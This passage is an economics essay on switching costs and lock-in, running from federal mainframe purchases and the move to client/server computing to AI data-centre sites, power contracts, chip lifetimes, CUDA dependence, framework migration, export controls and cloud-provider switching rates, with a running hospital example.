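In *Lock-in and the Costs of Switching Mainframe Computer Vendors*, Greenstein (1997) identifies operating systems and application software as the main sources of switching costs. He argues that buyers partly choose how dependent they become on a vendor, through everyday decisions about programming and maintenance.

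Managers at the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation did not know which computer they would get next, so they limited their dependence on any one machine by redesigning their programs to follow the 1974 standard for COBOL, a business programming language. When a Honeywell computer arrived in 1978, their own staff converted 232 programs, with about 313,000 lines of code, in two months. The conversion cost $47,430, or 15 cents a line, the lowest figure GAO found. The standard language was only part of the reason, because the programs were also fairly simple and well documented, and the people who had written them were still there.

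Standard languages left other problems unsolved. Each manufacturer had its own commands for telling the computer which files and resources a program needed, and machines could differ in how they stored data or sorted records. Manufacturers also added their own features to the standard languages. These were convenient and sometimes made programs run faster, but programmers had to remove them before moving a program to another manufacturer's computer.

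Agencies gave programmers little reason to avoid such features. According to the auditors, a typical programmer's reputation depended on getting programs working quickly and using little computer time, while the conversion cost came years later and often fell on someone else. In 1977, GAO's *Millions In Savings Possible In Converting Programs From One Computer To Another* estimated that conversion cost the government more than $450 million a year, of which over $100 million could be saved.

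Avoiding every vendor-specific feature would also be wasteful. After its conversion, the VA required standard languages unless programmers could justify and document an exception. It used Honeywell's own low-level language for only six program modules, where standard COBOL was less suitable, which limited future rewriting to a few known places.

Whether portable software is worth its price depends partly on how likely the organisation is to leave. If it costs our hospital an extra £20,000 a year and avoids £50,000 of later rewriting, it pays for itself when the chance of leaving in any given year is at least 40%, ignoring interest.

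### Whether federal buyers stayed with their suppliers

Large conversion costs alone do not show that buyers were locked in. Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement*, studied which mainframes federal offices bought between 1972 and 1983. He identified the purchases by comparing government inventories from year to year. He then counted how often offices with one existing vendor bought their next computer from the same company.

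| Existing vendor | Federal purchases from the same vendor | Private buyers staying with the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Honeywell | 84% | 60–80% |
| Univac | 73% | 60–80% |
| Burroughs | 60% | 60–80% |
| IBM | 56% | about 90% |
| Control Data | 46% | 60–80% |

IBM had the most loyal customers in private industry, but lost almost half of these federal purchases. Many people in federal computing blamed politics. Congressman Jack Brooks, whose 1965 law governed computer purchases, had a reputation for delaying orders from IBM.

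Greenstein tested another explanation with a multinomial logit, a statistical model of choices among several options. His main estimates used 559 to 613 purchases from the five vendors, depending on how he classified computers designed by two companies that had left the industry. The offices had systems from at most one vendor beforehand. The model gives each vendor *j* a score *u* based on such things as the office's existing equipment, the size of the new computer and the agency buying it. Then:

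probability of choosing vendor *j* = e^*u*ⱼ / (sum of e^*u* over all five vendors)

In one version of the estimates, having a system from Honeywell, Univac, Burroughs or Control Data already on site added 2.84 to that vendor's score, with other variables held constant, including the size and age of the existing equipment. Adding *x* to a vendor's score multiplies its odds against any competitor by e^*x*, so an existing system multiplied the odds by about 17.

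For IBM, the effect depended on which IBM computer the office had. The 360 and 370 families, popular in the 1970s, had compatible successors, and having one multiplied IBM's odds of being chosen again by about 6.6. Older IBM machines, such as the 1400 series, had only limited compatible upgrades. For offices with those machines the multiplier was about 0.6, so IBM gained nothing from having supplied the old computer. Federal offices had bought many of these older machines in the early 1960s, and the 1400 series was present in just over 40% of the purchases where IBM was the existing vendor.

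Greenstein concludes that compatibility influenced these choices as much as being the existing vendor did. Buyers with a 360 or 370 returned to IBM about as often as other vendors' customers returned to their own vendors, although IBM still had some disadvantage in the estimates. He thinks politics and incompatibility both played a part, and that incompatibility probably mattered more.

This is better evidence of switching costs than a loyalty rate alone, because it compares customers of the same company who faced different upgrade costs. But owners of the 360 and 370 may also have had the kind of work that IBM's newer machines did best, and the model can't fully separate that reason for staying with IBM from the cost of leaving.

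More surprisingly, the amount of equipment an office had from a vendor did little to predict whether it would buy from that vendor again. Greenstein suggests that many switching costs may be one-time set-up costs, such as installing an operating system and training staff. Another possible reason is that the gains from switching also grow with size. A hospital twice as large has about twice as much software to rewrite, but also saves about twice as much from a cheaper supplier. Fixed costs such as security approval would then weigh more heavily on small users.

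The sample includes only offices that bought a mainframe, so it leaves out those that kept their old one. According to GAO's *Continued Use of Costly, Outmoded Computers in Federal Agencies Can Be Avoided* (1980), only 2% of the government's large and medium computers used technology from 1975 or later. Yet newer equipment could have run the existing software without significant changes. The auditors blamed agencies for failing to recognise what old computers cost them, so the agencies' inertia involved little switching cost.

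*Lock-in and the costs of switching mainframe computer vendors* (Greenstein, 1995), a later review of the federal evidence, found that mainframes had many of the features associated with lock-in. It concluded that lock-in had affected several well-documented purchases, but that it was unclear whether lock-in had decided a wide range of purchases.

### Redesigning work takes longer than replacing machines

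In the late 1980s, networks of smaller computers began to compete with mainframes. In this arrangement, called client/server computing, personal computers handled what the user saw, while more powerful servers stored data and processed transactions. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, followed 12,545 American sites that had a mainframe in 1989, more than half of the country's mainframe users.

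By 1994, about 60% of the sites had added servers, but only 15% had removed their last mainframe. At a constant annual rate, half the sites would have taken about 22 years to stop using mainframes. However, the number leaving each year rose from 236 in 1990 to 516 in 1993, then fell to 421 in 1994. These figures may also miss some departures, since a fifth of the sites dropped out of the survey. Most sites began by putting new work on servers instead of expanding their mainframes, and left the old programs on the mainframes.

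The study used each site's software in 1989 to predict when it would buy its first server and when it would remove its last mainframe. Sites with the most software from their mainframe's manufacturer bought their first server later, but there was little sign that they removed their last mainframe later. This suggests that dependence on the manufacturer was not the main obstacle. Late removal was more closely associated with independent companies' software that ran on only one kind of mainframe. Many of these companies served markets too small to justify rewriting their products.

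Bresnahan and Greenstein also rejected the idea that computer departments held back the change to protect their own position. Sites with complex systems and a lot of software written in-house started later but removed their mainframes no later than others.

The best predictor of how early an organisation switched systems was how closely computing was tied to its daily work. Scientific and engineering sites, which mostly used computers for calculation, switched first. Banks, insurers and local governments were among the last, because their systems determined who did which job and what information each person received. For them, changing the computers meant redesigning the work, which the study calls co-invention, and this was harder than replacing the machines. The users with the most to gain in the long run were often the slowest to switch. They could also learn less from the organisations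 that had switched early, because those had simpler needs.

Redesigning work is itself a switching cost, so a bank that kept its mainframe to avoid that redesign could still be locked in by the definition used here, although a ban on exit fees would have done little to help it. Not every remaining mainframe was a sign of lock-in, since mainframes still handled some large tasks more reliably.

Comments by two economists, published with the study, identified further limits. Kenneth Flamm pointed out that Bresnahan and Greenstein had no price data and no direct measure of the cost of reorganising. They inferred complexity from the types of software in use, which he thought might be misleading. David Brownstone noted that users who expected conversion to get easier had a reason to wait.

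An organisation can gain more by waiting even when switching is already profitable. Suppose our hospital could switch today for £480,000 and gain £497,000, leaving it £17,000 ahead. If better tools would reduce the cost to £430,000 next year, and the gain would still last three years from the switch, waiting would leave it about £61,000 ahead in today's money. An observer might mistake the delay for lock-in.

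### Whether public buyers should count conversion costs

When a government asks for bids, it must decide whether to add conversion costs to a new supplier's price. The General Services Administration, which supervised large federal computer purchases, had no systematic way of doing so for most of the 1970s. A congressional committee resisted counting the full cost because this would favour vendors whose equipment was compatible with the existing machines.

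GAO argued that the government should count conversion costs and choose the lowest total. With the auditors' corrected figures, the existing supplier would have won two of their six cases, and the new supplier would still have won one. In the other three, the existing supplier had not bid, no longer made computers or had been disqualified. The auditors estimated that better figures could have saved about $5.1 million.

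Cabral and Greenstein (1990), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, objected that this calculation assumes suppliers would have bid the same prices under either rule. If the existing supplier knows that a competitor's bid will carry an extra charge for conversion, it can raise its own price.

In their model, two suppliers sell equally good computers. Suppose a computer costs the low-cost supplier £100,000 to provide and the high-cost supplier £110,000, while changing supplier costs an office £30,000. Both suppliers know these costs. If the government ignores the cost of changing when it compares bids, the low-cost supplier wins every contract by bidding just under £110,000. If the government counts it, each supplier keeps its existing customers and charges them up to £30,000 more than its competitor's cost.

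| Office's existing supplier | Total cost if bids ignore conversion | Total cost if bids count conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost supplier | £110,000 | £140,000 |
| High-cost supplier | £140,000, including £30,000 for conversion | £130,000 |

Ignoring conversion costs is cheaper overall unless more than three-quarters of the offices use the high-cost supplier. The low-cost supplier's existing customers get a better price, but some offices are forced to make a change that costs them more than it saves. Those offices will complain, especially if they have to pay for the conversion from their own budgets.

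The government can also do best by counting only part of the conversion cost. In one of Cabral and Greenstein's examples, the suppliers' costs are 1 and 1.1, conversion costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each supplier has half the offices. The average total cost per office is lowest, at about 1.21, when the government counts 21.5% of the conversion cost, compared with 1.35 if it ignores conversion and 1.55 if it counts the full amount.

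The argument depends on the government keeping to its rule. Once the bids are in, an office facing an expensive conversion would prefer to make an exception, and a supplier that expects exceptions has no reason to lower its price. The model also assumes that the buyer knows the conversion cost, but federal agencies had badly underestimated theirs. Offices that want to keep their supplier may instead exaggerate the cost. The draft federal rules of 1980 were meant to prevent this by excluding from the conversion cost any work that an agency should be doing anyway, such as documenting its programs.

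Cabral and Greenstein do not claim that the old federal policy was right. To judge it, officials needed to know whether the established suppliers had lower costs than their challengers, a question that does not appear in the records of the debate. GAO was right that agencies needed better estimates, because someone pays for the conversion under either rule. But the size of a conversion cost does not by itself justify counting all of it when comparing bids.

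Reducing the conversion cost saves money whether or not bids count it. In the example, if bids ignore the cost, cutting it from £30,000 to £15,000 saves £15,000 for each office that converts. If bids count it, no office switches, but the same cut lowers the price for every office by £15,000. Portable software can therefore be worth paying for even if an organisation never leaves its supplier.

Early discounts compensate some buyers for part of the higher prices they pay later. Farrell and Klemperer explain in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that suppliers use introductory offers and price wars to compete for customers who will later find it hard to leave, and that this competition can be fiercer than competition between compatible products. If a cloud provider offers our hospital £100,000 off the first year and then charges £50,000 more in each of the next three, the discount is worth less than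 the later increases, which have a present value of £113,000 at 10% interest.

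## Chips, data centres and power contracts

At the bottom of the AI stack, a company depends on a site (a building and its electricity supply) and on a chip supplier, usually the American company Nvidia. It can be locked into one without being locked into the other. For example, a company may have to stay at a site for 20 years but be free to change its chips every four, while one that rents machines in a different country each year may only ever run Nvidia chips.

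| Commitment | What it ties a company to | Usual length | What reopens the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | A site | Decades | New chips that the building can't power or cool |
| On-site gas turbines | A site | Until the grid connection arrives | The grid connection |
| Power purchase agreement | A power source, and sometimes a site | 10 to 20 years | Expiry or resale |
| Chips | A supplier | About 4 to 6 years | Each replacement and each expansion |
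| Computing contract | A provider, and often its chips | About 2 to 8 years | Expiry |

### Sites and electricity

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large data centre takes about 24 months to get from project approval to its first running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These estimates leave out the search for land and early planning permits, and those for countries outside the United States rest on few comparable projects. Reaching full capacity takes roughly another year. A company that decided to leave an American site and had to build a replacement would therefore need about three years.

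Much of the wait is for electricity. American projects that start with their own generators take about 18 months, while those that wait for the grid take about 30. New power plants take longer still. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) found that the typical American plant completed in 2024 took 55 months to go from connection request to commercial operation, up from 22 months in 2008. The wait for new plants may have stopped growing. According to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), plants that started up in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5.

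Equipment is also scarce. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article on recent work by the International Energy Agency (IEA), lists lead times of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. It also reports that developers have proposed 70 GW of on-site power at data centres, but only 5.6 GW is under construction. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA calculates that a site running on its own gas needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand to keep the supply reliable. Most operators therefore treat turbines as a temporary supply until they get a grid connection. They can then change their power source, but the data centre stays at the same site.

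Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data centre worth about $10 billion over its life. A year's delay costs about $550 million, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. Companies therefore have good reason to build wherever they can get power soonest, even if another site would be cheaper to run for the following decade.

Power purchase agreements, in which a buyer promises to pay a set price for a plant's output, often last longer than the chips they will power. Microsoft's 2024 agreement to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island lasts 20 years, as does Meta's 2025 agreement with a nuclear plant in Illinois. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) reports that technology companies are the largest corporate buyers of renewable power under such agreements and have also led in contracting existing nuclear plants. The IEA's *Data centre electricity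 use surged in 2025* estimates that the sector accounted for around 40% of all corporate power purchases in 2025.

A long contract can still be cheap to leave. If a company has agreed to pay $80 per megawatt-hour for 100 megawatts around the clock and the market price falls to $60, reselling a year's supply of 876,000 megawatt-hours loses it about $17.5 million. That is less than three days' revenue for a new data centre of the same size, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues put at nearly $200 million a month. Many agreements are purely financial, so the company can close a data centre without ending the power contract, or keep the data centre and let the contract run out.

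The building lasts longest. Meta spreads the cost of its buildings over 25 to 30 years in its accounts. But because of technical interrelatedness, a building can become unsuitable for new chips well before it wears out. The power used by an AI server in a given space rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027. A single rack of servers could then draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and some racks already weigh more than a pickup truck. An owner who builds for today's racks may find in four years that the floor, cooling or wiring can't support some of the chips on sale.

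### How long chips last

*The Compute Coalition* models a data centre over 12 years and assumes that the owner replaces the chips every four years. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of the initial cost of an AI data centre. If an owner spends $100 million at the start, including $80 million on equipment, and each replacement set costs the same, the replacements in years four and eight will cost another $160 million. About 62% of the 12-year total of $260 million is therefore still uncommitted on opening day.

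The chips can work for much longer than four years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) found that cloud providers retired three older Nvidia models seven to nine years after launch, although the chips still worked. It also cites a computing centre that replaced about 0.4% of its A100 chips and 0.8% of its H100s a year, six cards in total. The H100 figure is based on only two replacements over 146 days, so it can't show how the chips will age. A commonly quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from misreading Meta's count of interrupted training jobs, most of which ended with a restart.

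Investors are arguing about a different lifetime, the number of years over which companies spread the cost of chips in their accounts. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate this cost by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the companies' assumed lifetimes are unreasonable. Li Jia (2026), in *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, reports that Amazon has cut its estimated lifetime from six years to five, while Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, still use six.

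A chip's accounting life has little direct effect on whether replacing it makes financial sense. After three years of a five-year life, a $40,000 chip still has a book value of $16,000, but the owner has already spent the money and can recover only the chip's resale value. Replacing it is worthwhile if the gains from the new chip exceed the new chip's price minus the old one's resale value. A manager may still wait until the fifth year to avoid reporting a loss.

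Owners can start changing supplier before their old chips wear out, because they are also buying chips to expand. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. If a company with only Nvidia chips triples its capacity and buys half of the added capacity from other suppliers, those suppliers will provide a third of its total while all its old chips stay in service. Many mainframe users began moving to servers in the same way.

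### Computing commitments

Many AI companies rent their chips under contracts that require them to pay whether or not they use the capacity. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, said in its 2025 share prospectus that such contracts brought in 96% of its revenue in 2024 and lasted about four years on average. Four years is roughly one generation of chips.

Some newer commitments last longer. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. In February 2026 the companies added $100 billion over eight years, including about two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own Trainium chips. The agreement covers both Trainium3 and its successor, so OpenAI has already committed to a supplier for the next generation of chips, a choice it would ordinarily have reconsidered when that generation arrived.

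Short rentals keep the choice open, but they cost more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that in May 2026 the lowest on-demand rental price for one of Nvidia's GB200 chips was $10.50 an hour, and that buyers with multi-year contracts generally pay less. Our hospital could rent a chip for an afternoon and owe nothing afterwards. The cloud provider would be committed to the building and the chips for longer.

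### How CUDA ties code to Nvidia chips

A company's software may work only on Nvidia chips even after its contracts have run out. Nvidia released CUDA, its software for programming the chips, in 2007. How closely a program is tied to the chips depends on how the programmer uses CUDA.

Software is most closely tied to a particular chip in hand-written routines called kernels, which thousands of threads run in parallel. To make a kernel fast, a programmer fits it to the chip's memory, its instructions for multiplying matrices, and the way it groups threads. Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32, while the main data-centre chips from AMD, its closest American competitor, use groups of 64. AMD offers a tool that automatically translates most of Nvidia's CUDA commands, but a kernel written for groups of 32 can run slowly or give wrong answers after translation.

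Most programmers write few kernels. Instead, they call Nvidia's libraries of finished routines: cuBLAS for multiplying matrices, cuDNN for common steps in neural networks, and NCCL for passing data between chips. AMD has its own version of each, so moving to AMD means replacing one library call with another, unless AMD's version lacks a function or runs it too slowly.

With a framework, programmers don't even have to call the libraries themselves. In PyTorch, the most widely used framework for AI research, a programmer writes an instruction to multiply two matrices, and PyTorch picks a suitable routine for the chip. A simple PyTorch program can often run on AMD chips unchanged, because AMD's version of PyTorch accepts commands with "cuda" in their names. Programs need more adjustment to run on Google's TPU chips. A compiler translates the whole program, and programs whose data keep changing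 size may need rewriting to run well.

Dependence on Nvidia is therefore concentrated in a small amount of code that largely determines speed. Even customers who stay with Nvidia need to rewrite some of that code for new chips. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah et al., 2024) reported that a widely used kernel tuned for an earlier Nvidia chip reached only 35% of the H100's maximum speed, while a rewritten version reached 75%. Leaving CUDA adds the least work at a change of chip generation, when a company has to rewrite such kernels anyway and is also choosing which chips to buy.

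Rewriting software for a different chip costs about the same however many chips a buyer has, so small buyers take much longer to recover the cost. Suppose the engineering costs $50 million and the new chip does the same work for 20% less. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on computing would recover the cost in three months, while a company that spends $1 million a year would need 250 years. Small buyers can still switch if someone else does the rewriting and shares it, for example in PyTorch or in Triton, OpenAI's language for writing kernels that can run on both Nvidia and AMD chips.

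A chip's useful life can also end when Nvidia's software stops supporting it. According to Zeoli, CUDA 13.0, released in August 2025, dropped support for Nvidia's Volta chips eight years after their launch. Owners can keep using an older version of CUDA, but newer software may not work with it.

### TensorFlow and PyTorch

The leading framework for building neural networks has already changed from TensorFlow to PyTorch. Google released TensorFlow in November 2015, and it soon led the field. Facebook released PyTorch in January 2017. Horace He (2019), in *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019*, counted the papers at major research conferences that mentioned each framework. The table shows PyTorch's share of the two frameworks' combined total, calculated from his counts.

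| Conference | PyTorch's share in 2018 | PyTorch's share in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR (computer vision) | 41% | 69% |
| NAACL (language) | 26% | 76% |
| ACL (language) | 43% | 76% |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 31% | 57% |
| ICML (machine learning) | 37% | 57% |
| All five | 38% | 67% |

TensorFlow lost its lead to PyTorch even though its paper count at the five conferences rose slightly, from 278 to 285. PyTorch's count rose from 167 to 588 over the same period. As with Betamax, the leader fell behind because its rival took most of the market's growth.

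Individual researchers also switched. Ryan O'Connor reports in *PyTorch vs TensorFlow in 2023* that 55% of researchers who used TensorFlow in 2018 had moved to PyTorch by 2019, while 85% of PyTorch users stayed. At those rates, half of TensorFlow users would leave in about ten months, while half of PyTorch users would take more than four years to leave. If the same researchers had kept switching at these rates, PyTorch's share would have settled at 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.15), or 79%. O'Connor found that it rose from 7% to almost 80% within a few years, though new researchers must account for part of the rise.

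He's explanation begins with ease of use. In the original TensorFlow, a programmer had to describe the whole calculation before running it, which made mistakes hard to trace. PyTorch ran each line as it came, like ordinary code in Python, the language most researchers used. PyTorch's commands were also more consistent than TensorFlow's, which had changed several times, and it seemed to run about as fast. Google made line-by-line running the default in TensorFlow 2.0, in September 2019, but that version broke much existing code, and users who had to rewrite their programs could switch to PyTorch instead. OpenAI standardised on PyTorch in January 2020 and reported that some research ideas now took days to test instead of weeks.

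Leaving TensorFlow was easy for researchers because each paper is more or less a new project, with little old code to carry over. Companies that used TensorFlow in their products had more to rewrite, and in 2019 Horace He still found slightly more job advertisements for TensorFlow than for PyTorch (1,541 against 1,437). Nobody needed new hardware to switch because both frameworks called the same Nvidia libraries, so the move to PyTorch did not weaken Nvidia's position.

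### Large buyers that use several kinds of chip

Several of the largest AI developers now use chips from more than one company, according to their own and their suppliers' announcements. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs.

| Buyer | Chips | Date | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Google TPU | 2024 | 8,192 chips to train its main server model |
| Meta | AMD | 2024 | All live requests to its largest Llama model |
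| Anthropic | Google TPU | October 2025 | Up to 1 million chips, with over 1 GW due in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Amazon Trainium | October 2025 | Nearly 500,000 chips in operation |
| OpenAI | AMD | October 2025 | 6 GW planned, the first due in late 2026 |
| OpenAI | Amazon Trainium | February 2026 | About 2 GW planned |

The planned figures are weaker evidence than chips already in operation, but Anthropic already uses Trainium on a very large scale. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, its Trainium cluster in Indiana appears to have more computing power than all major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined, and nearly 500 megawatts came online within 18 months.

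Using several kinds of chip requires continuing work. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explained why some of Claude's answers got worse that August and September. The company runs Claude on Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium, each of which needs its own optimisations, and aims for equally good answers on all of them. A wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. Another change exposed a fault in the TPU compiler that disrupted the choice of the next word. Engineers took weeks to track down the problems, partly because the faults overlapped and showed up differently on different chips.

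These companies have mostly added suppliers without dropping Nvidia. In November 2025, a month after its TPU announcement, Anthropic committed $30 billion to computing from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia chips. A buyer may spread its orders because no single supplier can deliver enough, and the IEA expects a shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. So the deals show that large developers can run their models on other chips, but are weaker evidence of whether they would leave Nvidia if its chips were plentiful.

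Challengers also pay part of the cost of switching. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million of its shares at a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI takes delivery of AMD chips and AMD's share price rises. Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owner of a competing technology to offer this kind of subsidy, but a small buyer, such as a hospital that needs a few servers, is unlikely to get one.

Leaving Nvidia can also create a new dependence. Google and Amazon offer their chips mainly through their own clouds, so a company that rewrites its kernels for Amazon's Trainium chips has more reason to stay with Amazon's cloud. AMD, like Nvidia, sells chips that many data centres can install.

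### Chinese laboratories and Nvidia

American export controls have forced Chinese AI laboratories to look for alternatives to Nvidia's best chips, whether or not switching would be worth the expense. The US bars Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to Chinese companies. Many of these companies have instead rented the chips in data centres outside China, where they are legal to own.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this route. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), stated that the aim was to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China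 or certain other countries. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, where:

processing performance = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 of these chips, far fewer than a leading laboratory needs to train a large model. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above this level have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January, so its details could still change.

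Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, was short of computing power even before the rule. It paused new subscriptions in July 2026 after demand for Kimi K3 surged (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). It now expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

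That forecast comes from a company with an interest in the rule, and the complete loss of access it describes had not yet happened. It is also hard to attribute a delay to chips alone. The company's competitor Z.AI, for example, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' efforts to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The same source expected the chip rule to push the release into 2027.

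Moonshot has reportedly responded to the controls by looking for Nvidia chips elsewhere. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that a White House official accused it in July of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Documents described in Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026) point to a deal for 32 Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes them. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia in the week of the new rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. It has also asked about European data centres, mainly for serving its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. If these reports are right, Moonshot was willing to change country several times before it would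 change chip supplier.

CUDA is only part of the reason. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, had tried to train a model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but went back to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems. It still used Huawei's chips to run the trained model. Even a laboratory with fully portable software would struggle to find enough Chinese chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's production of AI chips will reach only 1 to 2% of the American level in 2026. Much of the dependence therefore comes from a shortage of alternative chips, which rewriting code can't fix. For this reason, the expected delay doesn't measure how hard it is to leave CUDA.

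The data centres that lost Chinese business had an easier adjustment. The new rule introduces licences for Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries but exempts many sales to American-owned companies, and data centres in Asia have begun approaching American customers, according to The Business Times. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. The owners may have to accept lower rents, but their buildings, power supplies and chips are still usable.

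## Cloud providers

Most organisations that use AI rent computing and storage from a cloud provider, often Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, rather than buying chips or signing power contracts. Our hospital would notice a change of provider, though the provider can replace its chips unnoticed. Much of the best evidence on how hard it is to switch providers comes from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025.

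### How a customer becomes tied to a cloud

Suppose the hospital starts with one program that books appointments. Its programmers run the program with Kubernetes, an open-source system for managing software across many servers. All three large clouds support Kubernetes, the program holds little data, and few people depend on it, so the hospital could probably move it to another provider within weeks.

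The programmers then start using services that only their provider offers. Amazon's DynamoDB database, for example, uses commands that Microsoft's and Google's databases don't accept. A program written for DynamoDB needs rewriting before it can move to another provider, while one written for PostgreSQL, an open-source database available on all three clouds, needs far fewer changes.

The hospital also comes to rely on the provider's identity and access system, whose rules control who can read or change each record. Every provider has its own format for these rules, and almost every program depends on them. To leave, the hospital would have to rewrite the rules and check that nurses could still open their patients' records and that outsiders could not.

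Leaving usually becomes expensive at this step, when the hospital builds its programs around the provider's own databases and access rules. Leaving can become expensive even while the hospital has little data and no long contract. Later steps add to the cost. Staff become skilled in the provider's tools and build new programs with them. As scans and records accumulate, so does the egress fee, the charge for moving data out. The hospital also tends to put new programs where its data already are, because reading records from another cloud is slower and can cost extra.

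Finally, the hospital may promise to spend a minimum amount in return for a discount. Suppose its services would cost £1 million a year at list price, and it gets 10% off by committing to spend £900,000 a year for three years. A competitor then offers to run one program for £230,000 that now costs the hospital £270,000. Moving the program would save nothing until the commitment ended, because the hospital would still owe its current provider £900,000 a year.

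The discount can also discourage a move at renewal. If the hospital moved the program and committed to spend less, its discount on the remaining £700,000 of services might fall to 5%. The hospital would then pay £35,000 more for those services, cancelling most of the £40,000 saving.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, warned in its *Cloud services market study final report* that the structure of these discounts can encourage customers to use one provider for all or most of their needs. The CMA later agreed that commitments influence where customers put their work, but concluded that they do not harm competition in their current form, because other providers can match them and still make a profit. In the hospital's case, the competitor would have to cut its price by a further £35,000 to make up for the lost discount, which a large provider may be able to afford more easily than a small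 one.

### Market shares and the switching rate

British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020, according to the CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation Summary of final decision* (2025). The CMA calculated market shares for the UK and the European Economic Area together and published them as ranges to protect confidential data.

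| Provider | Share of basic computing and storage, 2024 | Share of services for building and running software, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

AWS and Microsoft had also earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years. The CMA concluded that competition was not working well and that customers were locked into their first choice of provider. Its widely quoted figure of £500 million a year in harm is only an illustration of what customers would overpay if prices were 5% above the competitive level (£10.5 billion minus £10.5 billion / 1.05). The CMA did not estimate that prices were 5% too high.

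The summary states that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year. The detailed figure, in the CMA's *Appendix H*, is much lower, at about 0.1%. The CMA compared yearly spending records from AWS, Microsoft and Google for customers who spent more than $1,000 a year. It counted a customer as switching if:

- its spending with one of the three fell by at least 85% in a year, and
- its spending with the other two rose by at least 60% of the amount it had cut.

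If our hospital spent £1 million with AWS, it would have to cut this to £150,000 or less and spend at least £510,000 more with Microsoft or Google.

| Year | Customers who switched | All customers | Switching rate | Share of revenue that switched | Switching rate in the provisional findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 41 | 36,310 | 0.11% | 0.008% | 0.92% |
| 2021 | 38 | 42,325 | 0.09% | 0.009% | 0.84% |
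| 2022 | 41 | 47,031 | 0.09% | 0.13% | 0.86% |

The last column comes from the provisional version of the CMA's *Appendix H*, published in January 2025. Its rates are eight to ten times higher than the final ones, although both versions give the same thresholds. The CMA does not explain the change in the final version. It advises readers to rely on the general size of the results, not the exact numbers. Switching between the three providers is rare in both versions.

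If 0.1% of remaining customers left each year, half of today's customers would be gone in about 690 years. At the provisional rate of about 0.9%, it would take 77 years. Neither number is a sensible forecast, because AWS only began renting out servers in 2006.

The half-life is an upper bound on lock-in because some customers stayed by choice. The CMA's method also misses some departures. It leaves out customers who moved to a smaller provider or to their own servers, and those whose names did not match closely enough in two companies' records. It can also miss slow moves. If the hospital cut its AWS spending from £1 million to £500,000 one year and £100,000 the next, it would not count as switching in either year, because neither fall (50%, then 80%) was large enough.

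Slow moves matter most for large customers, but few of the customers who switched were large. Between 70 and 80% of those who switched fell within a single spending band (the CMA withheld the amounts), and most spent less than average. They may have had simpler systems or only been trying out a provider.

### What it costs to move the data

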